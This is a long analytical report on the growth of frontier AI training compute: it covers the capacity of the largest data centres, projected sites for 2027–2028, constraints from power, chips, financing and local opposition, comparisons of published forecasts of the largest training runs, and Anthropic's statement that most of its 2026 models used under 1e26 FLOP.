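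Both rates are uncertain. The 3.3x figure comes from only ten data points, each with a margin of error in its date and capacity. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within those margins, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. The trend line has fit the data well so far. Extended to the end of November 2026, it gives about 1.45 million H100-equivalents for the largest site, close to the estimated 1.475 million at Colossus 2.

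### From larger sites to larger runs

The compute of a training run at the largest site would grow with the site's capacity and the run's length if developers always gave one run the same share of the site, at the same utilisation and in the same number format. The length of training runs for the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year.

| What grows | Growth of the largest run per year |
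|---|---|
| Site capacity (3.3x) and run length (1.4x) | 4.6x |
| Site capacity only (3.3x) | 3.3x |
| IT power only (2.3x), without better chips | 2.3x |

The total in the first row is in the middle of the 4–5x trend, but it depends on the growth rate used for run length. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling gave a lower rate, 1.2x a year for notable models since 2010, which would reduce the total to 4.0x.

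Once runs reach their practical limit of about nine months, larger sites alone give 3.3x growth a year, which is below the trend. Developers would then have to increase the share of a site they give to one run, or the number of sites, by 1.2x a year to sustain 4x growth and by 1.5x to sustain 5x.

### The sites due in 2027 and 2028

The table shows the largest projects that Epoch AI expects to open or expand by the end of 2029. Each row gives the site's total at that date, including what is already running.

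| Site | Main user | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | February 2027 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | $58 billion |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google DeepMind (speculative) | October 2027 | 1,006 MW | 2,011,000 | $38 billion |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta (speculative) | November 2027 | 1,133 MW | 2,251,000 | $43 billion |
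| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | $73 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | 4,528,000 | $86 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | OpenAI | November 2028 | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 | $53 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | December 2028 | 1,750 MW | 5,104,000 | $66 billion |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | December 2028 | 1,117 MW | 2,836,000 | $42 billion |
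| Meta Hyperion, complete | Meta | December 2029 | 2,064 MW | 5,240,000 | $78 billion |

The evidence behind these dates varies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes a completion date for each of the ten buildings from Texas filings and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. Three buildings, with 925,000 H100-equivalents, should be running by November 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* starts from a stormwater permit, which gives the end of 2027 for that part of the construction, and adds a year because the work is at an early stage.

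Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes that nine new buildings will take two years from May 2026, when workers were still levelling the ground. Epoch AI's earlier *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast four buildings and 3.3 GW by late 2027, but Microsoft had changed its plans by May 2026.

#### The gap in 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expected Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to bring the record for the largest site back to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028. Epoch has since revised most of these estimates.

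| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.5 million in November 2026 |
| Cedar Rapids, first phase | 1.0 million in November 2026 | 0.5 million in December 2026 |
| Cedar Rapids, complete | 3.5 million in November 2027 | 2.3 million in November 2027 |
| Hyperion, first capacity | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million in December 2028 |

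The gap between the largest site and Epoch's trend line was smaller at first than Epoch expected, because Colossus 2 grew by a third in the autumn. But the projections no longer show a return to the trend. The trend line reaches about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and Cedar Rapids, the largest site by then, would have 43% of that. The largest site's capacity would grow only about 1.5x from late November 2026 to the end of 2027. Even if Fairwater Wisconsin opens on time in May 2028, it will have little more than half the capacity needed to match the trend.

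Of the two large revisions, Hyperion's reflects a delay caused by its power supply, while the one for Cedar Rapids reflects a change in Epoch AI's assumptions about chips. Epoch's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records that on 30 October Epoch reduced the expected number of Rubin chips at Cedar Rapids from 325,000 to 197,000 and added 202,000 of the older B300s. The log lists no change in the site's power.

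Cedar Rapids also shows how much the forecasts for 2027 depend on 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, its peak speed would be

202,000 × 2.5e15 + 197,000 × 4e15 = 1.3e21 FLOP/s.

Colossus 2 already has 1.46e21. By Epoch's figures, the Rubin buildings would do 2.2 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt as the B300 buildings, but almost exactly the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains in 16 bits would therefore gain little by moving from Blackwell to Rubin, and capacity would grow only as fast as the power supply.

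A 90-day run that ends on 31 December 2027 has to start in early October, before the second phase of Cedar Rapids opens. If the run used all of Colossus 2 at its projected size and 40% utilisation, it would perform 5.6e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.1e28 in 8-bit. Both totals are below the 1.5e28 to 2.5e28 FLOP needed to stay on the trend.

### What could delay the new sites

#### Power

Electricity is the clearest cause of delay so far. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, reports that three buildings on the campus looked complete in September and several others were close. But Epoch expects no computing capacity there until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy Louisiana plans to have 1,508 MW of gas turbines running next to the site. The rest of the capacity has to wait for another gas plant in 2029. The tents at Prometheus also had to wait for power, on a smaller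 scale. Hyperion may start sooner than Epoch expects. Epoch assumes that all nine buildings will be running by the end of 2028, but some could start earlier if Meta finds temporary power.

The known power request for Cedar Rapids covers only part of the project. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* reports that a company connected to QTS asked for 616 MW, which matches the first phase. Assuming a ratio of 1.4, the complete site would need nearly 1,600 MW of facility power, almost 1,000 MW more than the request. That additional power is for the second phase, which makes the site a record-holder.

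Many builders avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. According to Epoch AI, at least three of the seven Stargate sites will have gas plants on the campus. Cleanview found that Crusoe, which is developing Goodnight with Google, applied in January 2026 for a permit to build a 933 MW gas plant there. The New Mexico site is to run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators because it has no outside supply. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, which covers the Shackelford site, lists 2.58 GW of generating capacity for 1.4 GW of IT power. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it requires obtaining and installing a lot of power equipment. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a large expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. By that estimate,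 a company that decides now would be too late for 2027 and probably for 2028.

#### Chips and memory

The same 2024 study projected that power would limit training runs first and chip production second. The main constraints on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the chip and its memory in one unit, and making high-bandwidth memory. Even so, the study concluded that factories could probably supply enough chips for 4x growth to continue until 2030.

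Demand has grown very large since then. The seven Stargate sites alone have over 9 GW of planned capacity, enough for 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI says was all the AI computing capacity in the world at the end of 2025. A single record site needs a much smaller share of supply. Cedar Rapids would take about 400,000 packages, roughly as many as Abilene has now. A chip shortage would therefore be more likely to slow the industry's total growth than to keep one company from filling one site. Late delivery of Rubin would do more damage, because a site that opened with Blackwell chips instead would have less than half the 8-bit capacity per megawatt.

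#### Local opposition

Opposition has had less effect on the largest projects than on future ones, because bans and moratoriums mainly limit where a company could start a site for 2029 or later. According to Epoch AI, the town of Lordstown, Ohio, has banned further data centres, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) reported in January that another Ohio township had imposed a 90-day moratorium. But the Lordstown Stargate site will probably have no more than 0.3 GW, and none of the sites expected to set a record in 2027 or 2028 is in Ohio or Michigan.

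#### Financing

Epoch AI estimates that the eight sites in the table would cost about $495 billion in total, including roughly $100 billion for capacity already running. Hyperion could cost much more than the $78 billion Epoch estimates. The Next Web puts it at over $200 billion, up from $10 billion when Meta announced it in December 2024. That plan includes ten gas plants with more than 7 GW of capacity, well over twice what Epoch's version of the site would need. Meta is using a $27 billion financing deal that keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet.

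Cloud companies can no longer count on paying for this expansion from their income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview of its research, reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Any further growth in spending has to be funded by savings, borrowing or new shares. However, Epoch concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity.

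Epoch published both findings before AI shares fell in autumn 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, which leaves companies more dependent on the bond market when they are already issuing many bonds. Oracle is the most exposed of the five because it owns the chips at several Stargate sites and had financing trouble before shares fell. The Joyce Foundation reported that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital withdrew from the Michigan site over "shifting market sentiment" and concerns about Oracle's debt. Work there still went ahead, and Epoch later found active development at all seven Stargate sites.

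Builders have finished or nearly finished many of the shells for sites due in 2027, and leaving them empty would waste the money already spent. But chips and servers make up about two thirds of a site's cost, and companies buy most of them late in the project, so a financing squeeze could still leave a finished building partly empty. It would do more harm to projects due in 2028 and 2029.

### Whether the pace will hold

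The best reason to expect continued growth is that companies can build faster than projected. SpaceXAI needed less than eight months for the first cluster at Colossus 2, so a site that sets a record in late 2027 may not be visible yet. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) also found that the power capacity of new proposals for giant sites was still expanding at a record pace in the first half of 2026. But proposals are weak evidence because companies can abandon them cheaply.

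Developers can also combine neighbouring sites. Shackelford is 20 km from Abilene, and OpenAI is the user of both. Together they would have 1.9 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and 4.6 million a year later. With a fast enough network between them, OpenAI could train on both as if they were one site.

Most of the evidence points to slower growth. At 3.3x a year, the largest site would need about 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Even with as much capacity per megawatt as Epoch expects in New Mexico, that would take 6 GW of IT power, and no site in Epoch's projections exceeds 2.3 GW. If every project opened on time, the record would reach 5.1 million by then, growing 1.8x a year from its present level.

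Projects often open late, too. Between June and July 2026, Epoch AI moved the expected opening of Shackelford's first building from January to August 2027 and delayed the first two buildings at Goodnight by six months. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* still gives October 2027 as the completion date for the whole site. That leaves less than eight months between the second building and the last, whereas at Abilene the final six buildings took more than ten months after the second building.

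A fast builder could still beat these projections, but to keep the largest site on its growth trend through 2027, it would need a site more than twice the size of the largest one planned. I therefore assume growth of about 1.5x for the largest site in 2027 rather than 3.3x. At that rate, if run length and number format stay the same, the largest training runs can grow 4–5x that year only if developers roughly triple the share of their computing capacity that goes to those runs, or use several sites for one run.

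## Published projections of the largest runs in 2026 and 2027

Published estimates of the largest training runs in 2026 and 2027 range from about 1.2e27 FLOP for the end of 2026 to 2e28 FLOP for March 2027. Most of the gap comes from how forecasters count operations, how long they assume a run lasts, and how much of a company's computing capacity they assume it uses. They disagree much less about how many chips there would be.

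### Extending the trend

In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow and concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus of 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power for a run spread across the United States | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29–5e30 |
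| Training data | 6e28–2e32 |
| Steps that must happen one after another | 3e30–1e32 |

A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which used a cluster with 27 MW of capacity. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double their speed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW, or roughly 200 times the capacity used for Llama 3.1. With the fourfold efficiency gain alone, the run would need 34 GW.

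Growth of 4x a year from Llama 3.1, the rate Epoch used, would imply training compute of 1.2e27 FLOP at the end of 2026, 4.7e27 at the end of 2027 and 2e29 in September 2030. Epoch itself gave no figures for 2026 or 2027. It assessed what would be technically possible and left open whether companies would pay for it.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its median scenario, compared with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The first model above 1e28 FLOP appears in 2028 in the median scenario, 2027 in the aggressive one and 2029 in the conservative one.

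The inputs to the median scenario also imply a size for the largest run:

- Cluster at the start of 2025: $3 billion ÷ $34,000 per H100, including servers and network = 88,000 chips.
- Speed achieved: about 5e14 FLOP/s per chip, which is half the 16-bit peak or a quarter of the 8-bit peak.
- Duration: 100 days, or 8.6e6 seconds.
- Total: 88,000 × 5e14 × 8.6e6 = 3.8e26 FLOP.

At a growth rate of 4.6x a year, the largest training run reaches 8.1e27 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 3.7e28 a year later. Spending on the largest cluster triples every year and accounts for most of the growth. The largest run passes 1e28 FLOP in February 2027, which fits Epoch's date of 2028 if Epoch counted models at the start of each year, as it did for its other totals.

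### Working down from the world's chips

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, came with a separate forecast of computing capacity, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean started with all the AI chips in the world, then estimated the leading company's share and how much of that share would go to training.

| Training period | World total, H100-equivalents | Company's share | Used for training | Run, FLOP |
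|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 |
| April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 |

For the run that ends in February 2026, the shares give 18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 = 648,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, which Dean uses for the company's yearly totals, they deliver 4.0e27 FLOP in eight months.

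The 2e28 FLOP figure for March 2027 counts 16-bit operations and covers both pretraining and later training. Dean also gives it as 4e28 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. For the rest of 2027, the company keeps training the same model rather than starting a new large pretraining run, adding 1e28 FLOP by August and another 1e28 by December. Epoch would count all of this towards one model in its database, for a total of 4e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

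Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used some of Dean's assumptions but gave the largest run a much smaller share. They expected total AI compute to grow 4.1x a year, a weighted average of Dean's 3.4x and a historical rate of 6.3x. They expected 40% of this compute to go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run would get between 5% and 50% of the world's training compute for the year, with a median of about 16%. They made this range wider than in recent years, when the share varied from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

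Their median forecast was two models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and ten by the end of 2027, with none above 1e28 until 2028. The 90% intervals for the number of models above 1e27 are zero to five in 2026 and one to twenty in 2027. Their assumptions, applied to the 1.35e26 FLOP of training they counted for 2023, give a median largest run of 1.5e27 FLOP in 2026 and 4.5e27 in 2027.

Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their intervals. This is modest support, since some of the intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 1e23 FLOP in 2023.

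### Starting from one training system

The forecaster Vladimir Nesov starts from the power available to a single training system. In mid-2026, Nesov estimated that models released in 2026 had used systems of about 300 MW, enough for 200,000 H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic, three months at 40% utilisation gives:

200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP.

For 2027 models, Nesov assumed a gigawatt of Blackwell chips, which would deliver 6e27 FLOP in the same time. Both figures cover pretraining only.

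Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, from spring 2025, estimated that Abilene's 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips could pretrain a model with 4e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic over three and a half months. A three-month run would use 3.4e27 FLOP, close to the later estimate of 6e27 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is equal to 3e27 in 16-bit. The two estimates therefore describe almost the same system, but the earlier one gives the year the chips would be installed and the later one gives the year the model would appear.

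Josh You of Epoch AI thought in late 2025 that no developer would do a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. He told the publication Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to finish the run. He considered it irresponsible to tie up that much capacity when OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments.

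### GPT-6 and the threshold of 1e27

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, September 2025) predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that new reinforcement learning methods had allowed developers to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI could therefore make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less compute, and competition left it little time to apply the methods to a larger model.

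Epoch did not expect this saving to last. Before the new methods, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. By one estimate, compute for the later stages was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling it would take about as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier growth, "though perhaps not for long". It also warned that a shortage of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks could hinder this growth.

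Nesov's *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* instead projected that Google and Anthropic would probably be the first to take the next step up in size, in late 2026 or early 2027, with OpenAI behind them.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a crowd-forecasting question on the probability that a model published by 31 May 2027 will have taken at least 1e27 FLOP to train. The answer depends on the developer's own statement, or on Epoch's estimate if there is none. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a mid-December 2025 consensus of 81% for a US developer and 55% for a developer elsewhere. The second probability looks high, since American companies did all the record runs described here.

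### The projections on one basis

The last column of this table converts each projection to a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic. It halves 8-bit figures and scales longer runs down in proportion, but keeps each forecaster's utilisation assumption.

| Projection | Run, FLOP | Format and length | Stages | 16-bit, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, 4x path | 1.2e27, end of 2026 | 16-bit, 112 days | All | 1.0e27 |
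| | 4.7e27, end of 2027 | 16-bit, 135 days | All | 3.1e27 |
| Dean, April 2025 | 4e27, February 2026 | 16-bit, 8 months | All | 1.5e27 |
| | 2e28, March 2027 | 16-bit, 12 months | All | 4.9e27 |
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | 1.5e27, 2026 | Not stated | All | 1.5e27, unconverted |
| | 4.5e27, 2027 | Not stated | All | 4.5e27, unconverted |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, spring 2025 | 4e27, on 2026 hardware | 16-bit, 3.5 months | Pretraining | 3.4e27 |
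| Epoch AI, May 2025, median | 8.1e27, start of 2027 | Either, 128 days | All | 5.7e27 |
| | 3.7e28, start of 2028 | Either, 144 days | All | 2.3e28 |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | GPT-6 above GPT-4.5 | Not stated | All | No figure |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | 81% for 1e27 by the end of May 2027 | Any | All | No figure |
| You, late 2025 | 1e27, not before 2027 | Not stated | Pretraining | No figure |
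| Nesov, mid-2026 | 1.3e27, models of 2026 | 8-bit, 3 months | Pretraining | 6.5e26 |
| | 6e27, models of 2027 | 8-bit, 3 months | Pretraining | 3.0e27 |

(The figures for both Epoch AI scenarios and for Kumar and Manning are calculated from their assumptions. The row for Epoch's 2024 study assumes that runs lengthen by 20% a year from Llama 3.1's 72 days and stay in 16-bit arithmetic until after 2027.)

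On this basis, counting all training instead of just pretraining makes little difference. Another 90 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips at 10% utilisation would raise the pretraining figures by 25%.

For runs that end around the start of 2027, the original figures range from 1.2e27 to 2e28 FLOP, a factor of 17. On the common basis, the range is 1.0e27 to 5.7e27 FLOP, a factor of less than six. Nesov's lower figure for 2026 is for models trained on late-2025 hardware.

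### Where the differences come from

Dean's projected run for March 2027 and Nesov's for 2027 are useful to compare because both forecasters started by estimating a company's total capacity. The table lists their assumptions, using 3.5 GW for the company in Nesov's projection, the middle of the 3–4 GW range.

| | Dean | Nesov | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's H100-equivalents | 5.3 million | 3.4 million | 1.6 |
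| Share for the run | 36% | 29% | 1.3 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Length | 12 months | 3 months | 4.1 |
| **Total, 16-bit FLOP** | **1.8e28** | **3.0e27** | **6** |

Hardware accounts for a factor of only 1.6 in the gap between Dean's and Nesov's projections. The length of the run matters most, since it helps determine the run's share of the company's computing for the year. Dean's run gets 36% of the company's chips for a whole year, while Nesov's gets 29% for a quarter of a year, or about 7% of the year's computing. Counting in different formats makes the gap look smaller than it is. Nesov's published 6e27 is a third of Dean's 2e28, but the run it describes is about a sixth as large.

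Dean's hardware forecast has held up well. Dean expected the leading company to have 1.6 million H100-equivalents from July 2025 to February 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity has since grown fourfold a year, it will average 5.3 million from April 2026 to March 2027, as Dean forecast. Dean also forecast a world total of 18 million for the end of 2025, close to Epoch's estimate of about 20 million.

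The weak point in Dean's projection is the share of compute assigned to one run. Dean estimated that 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to training runs, then assumed that the leading company would use all its training compute on a single model. If final runs take only about 5% of OpenAI's compute, as Denain and Wu's estimate suggests, Dean's projection falls from 1.8e28 to 2.5e27 FLOP. Dean called the forecast of how companies would use their chips "a best guess not an informed forecast", and was more confident about chip production.

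Epoch's median scenario of May 2025 has the same weakness. In it, the cost of a cluster triples every year, from $3 billion to $27 billion by the start of 2027. At Epoch's current figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, the servers and networking at Colossus 2 cost $32 billion and those at Abilene $21 billion. Clusters of the predicted price therefore exist, but their owners have divided them among several users and jobs. In the scenario, all the notable training runs of 2026 together need only about 1 GW, less than a third of the power at the four large Nvidia-based sites.

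Epoch AI made the most generous assumption in its 2024 study. To estimate the largest run that could be spread across the United States, it assumed that one company would have a third of the country's power for AI data centres and use 80% of it for a single run. Those shares are reasonable for estimating a technical limit, but much too high as a prediction of what a company with paying customers would do.

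### The case for a slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that growth has to slow even if companies want larger runs. It traces the largest training systems, starting with GPT-4's.

| Year | System | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell packages | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion |
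| 2028, if the pace holds | Not specified | 1.5e22 | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, peak speed grew about 150-fold. That is 12x every two years, or 3.5x a year, which is below the trend of 4–5x a year. Lower-precision arithmetic could make up the difference. If developers used 16-bit arithmetic in 2022, 8-bit in 2024 and 4-bit in 2026, peak speed on the same systems would grow 24x every two years, or 4.9x a year.

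Most of the growth in computing came from higher spending. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that cost grows 2.35x a year and computing per dollar about 1.4x. A system on the same path would cost $770 billion by 2030, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once spending stops growing, computing would grow only 1.4x a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years.

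Nesov later brought his date for the start of the slowdown forward to 2027. Maintaining the earlier pace of growth would require a training system of about 5 GW in 2028, but by autumn 2025 company plans suggested only about 2 GW. Epoch's current projections are consistent with this, since none of the sites it expects by the end of 2029 exceeds 2.3 GW of IT power.

In the discussion below *Slowdown After 2028*, Dean accepted that growth would slow but expected a milder drop. Dean started from chip production instead of cost. For the next few years, Dean multiplied 1.35x for better chips, 1.65x for more chips and 1.5x for the growing share of chips used in a single run, for a total of 3.4x a year. Once that share could no longer grow, Dean expected 1.2x from better chips and 1.3x from more of them, or 1.56x a year. Another commenter pointed out that chips would become cheaper if Nvidia's profit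 margin shrank, though this could happen only once. Nesov calculated that even removing 60% of a system's cost would save less than three of the 22 years.

Construction time could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and completion. If the 2025 trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Epoch applied this mainly to a company's total capacity, because a company can still enlarge its largest training run by giving it a larger share of that capacity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases a slowdown scenario on OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending and estimates how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress.

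A company's computing capacity also can't grow faster than the world's for long. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, slightly faster than the 2.25x Dean assumed for the world total. If OpenAI's capacity grew 4x a year and the world's grew 2.5x, OpenAI's share would rise from 12.5% to half by the end of 2028. After that, its growth would have to slow towards the world's rate.

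These limits on money, construction and chips mostly apply from 2027, so they can't explain why the record for a single run has grown so slowly since early 2025.

### Which projections can already be judged

Dean's forecast of 4e27 FLOP for February 2026 was far too high. The largest run with a published estimate at that time was Grok 4's, at 5e26 FLOP, an eighth of the forecast. Some months later, GPT-6 Astra reached almost 1e27, about a quarter of the forecast. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, found compute growth "mostly on pace", with the largest run as a possible exception. The group's best guess was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5's, but it stressed that this was very uncertain, because companies reveal so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed.

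The forecast of 2e28 FLOP for March 2027 could still come true, but it would require a training run about twenty times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Even all of Colossus 2 could deliver less than a quarter of that compute in 90 days of 16-bit training. Epoch's median scenario of May 2025 is also close to failing, since it implies a run eight times the size of GPT-6 Astra's by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario, with no model above 1e28 FLOP until 2029, remains plausible.

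Kumar and Manning came much closer. Their median forecast for the largest run of 2026 is about one and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They expected two models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of the year. No model is above that threshold in the published estimates, though GPT-6 Astra would be if its estimate is slightly too low. A count of either zero or one is within their interval.

Nesov's forecast of 1.3e27 for the models of 2026 is also close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This forecast was easier because several of the year's models were already out. The two figures could agree by chance, since Nesov's covers only pretraining and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra covers all training.

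Epoch was right that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, but training compute has not returned to the earlier growth rate. You's prediction about pretraining has also held so far, because pretraining is only part of a total of almost 1e27 FLOP. On present estimates, OpenAI moved before Google and Anthropic, contrary to Nesov's expectation, though outsiders know too little about those companies' runs to be sure.

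Growth from Llama 3.1 at the rate in Epoch's 2024 study gives 1.2e27 FLOP for the end of 2026. That projection looks accurate, but starting from Llama 3.1 makes it look better. Kumar and Manning list a larger model from 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 FLOP. From Gemini Ultra to GPT-6 Astra, the record for training compute grew about 2.9x a year, well below the 4x that Epoch considered feasible.

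The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question remains open until June 2027, and a small change in one estimate could decide it. RAND accepts Epoch's estimate whatever its confidence rating, so a figure just above 1e27 FLOP would count even if the true value might be half as large. A statement from the developer would override Epoch's estimate.

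## What companies have disclosed about the runs of 2026

Outside estimates are the only check on most of these projections. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave its own figure and described runs far smaller than the new sites allow.

### Anthropic's statement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and in many cases "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, posted the same figure that day and added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

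A run of 1e26 FLOP would use less than five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and a fifth of that of Grok 4. To stay on the trend of 4–5x growth per year, a run at the end of 2026 would need 40 to 50 times 1e26 FLOP.

The statement covers only "most" released models, and a small model counts as much as a large one. It excludes three models in Kaplan's charts that Anthropic has kept internal, from August, September and November. The November model is the strongest one the company uses. Kaplan and McCandlish gave no compute figure for any of the three, or for any named model.

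McCandlish clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. It is less clear whether the limit also includes text that other models generated for the training data. If a larger model wrote part of a smaller one's training text, the smaller model benefited from the larger model's training run, which its own total leaves out.

#### Why outside estimates were too high

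Nesov estimated the size of Anthropic's Opus models from their prices. The cost of serving a token depends on how many parameters the model uses for it and how efficiently the chips work, so assuming too high a utilisation makes the estimated model size too large. Nesov had assumed 60–70% utilisation and now thinks 40% is more likely.

Nesov also halved the assumed amount of training text, from 120 tokens per parameter to 60, counting only the parameters used for each token. Together, the changes reduce the estimate for pretraining an Opus 4 model by a factor of four:

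- Before: 6 × 6.5e11 parameters × (120 × 6.5e11) tokens = 3.0e26 FLOP.
- After: 6 × 4.5e11 parameters × (60 × 4.5e11) tokens = 7.3e25 FLOP.

The new figure leaves room for some reinforcement learning below 1e26. But Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the result doesn't independently confirm that statement.

Estimates based on benchmark scores can go wrong in a similar way. They rely on the usual relationship between compute and scores, so they are too high for a developer with unusually efficient methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the small runs and considers training compute a poor indicator of a model's capabilities.

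### Small runs on very large sites

At 40% utilisation, a site with one million H100-equivalents performs 4.0e20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take it

1e26 ÷ 4.0e20 = 2.5e5 seconds, or about three days.

Over 90 days, the same run would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of New Carlisle's total. At that site's ratio of chips to power, it would use about 41 MW of IT power.

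Anthropic can have gigawatts of capacity and still train most of its models this way because final runs are a small part of its computing. At 40% utilisation, the chips it had at the end of 2025 would perform 1.5e28 operations in a year, enough for about 150 runs of 1e26 FLOP. Ten such runs would take 7% of the total, similar to the 5% estimated for OpenAI's final runs.

Epoch estimated a cost of about $2 per chip-hour for Grok 4. At that rate, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

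Most of the rest goes to research, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for it, 凤凰网 reports. A developer with more chips can test more ideas and find methods that reduce the compute needed for the final run.

A developer also has to serve the model after training it, and a smaller model takes less computation per token to serve. Serving takes a third as much arithmetic per token as pretraining, so it uses more computation in total than pretraining once customers have used more than three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For the Opus model in Nesov's revised estimate, that point comes at 81 trillion tokens.

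Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any run above 1e26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research. This is a prediction, and Anthropic's own largest models may not fit it.

### Mythos, Fable and the unreleased models

Anthropic's current models increase in size from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. Replying to backslashN, Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 1e26 FLOP, and thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. The models below that amount would then include the earlier Opus versions.

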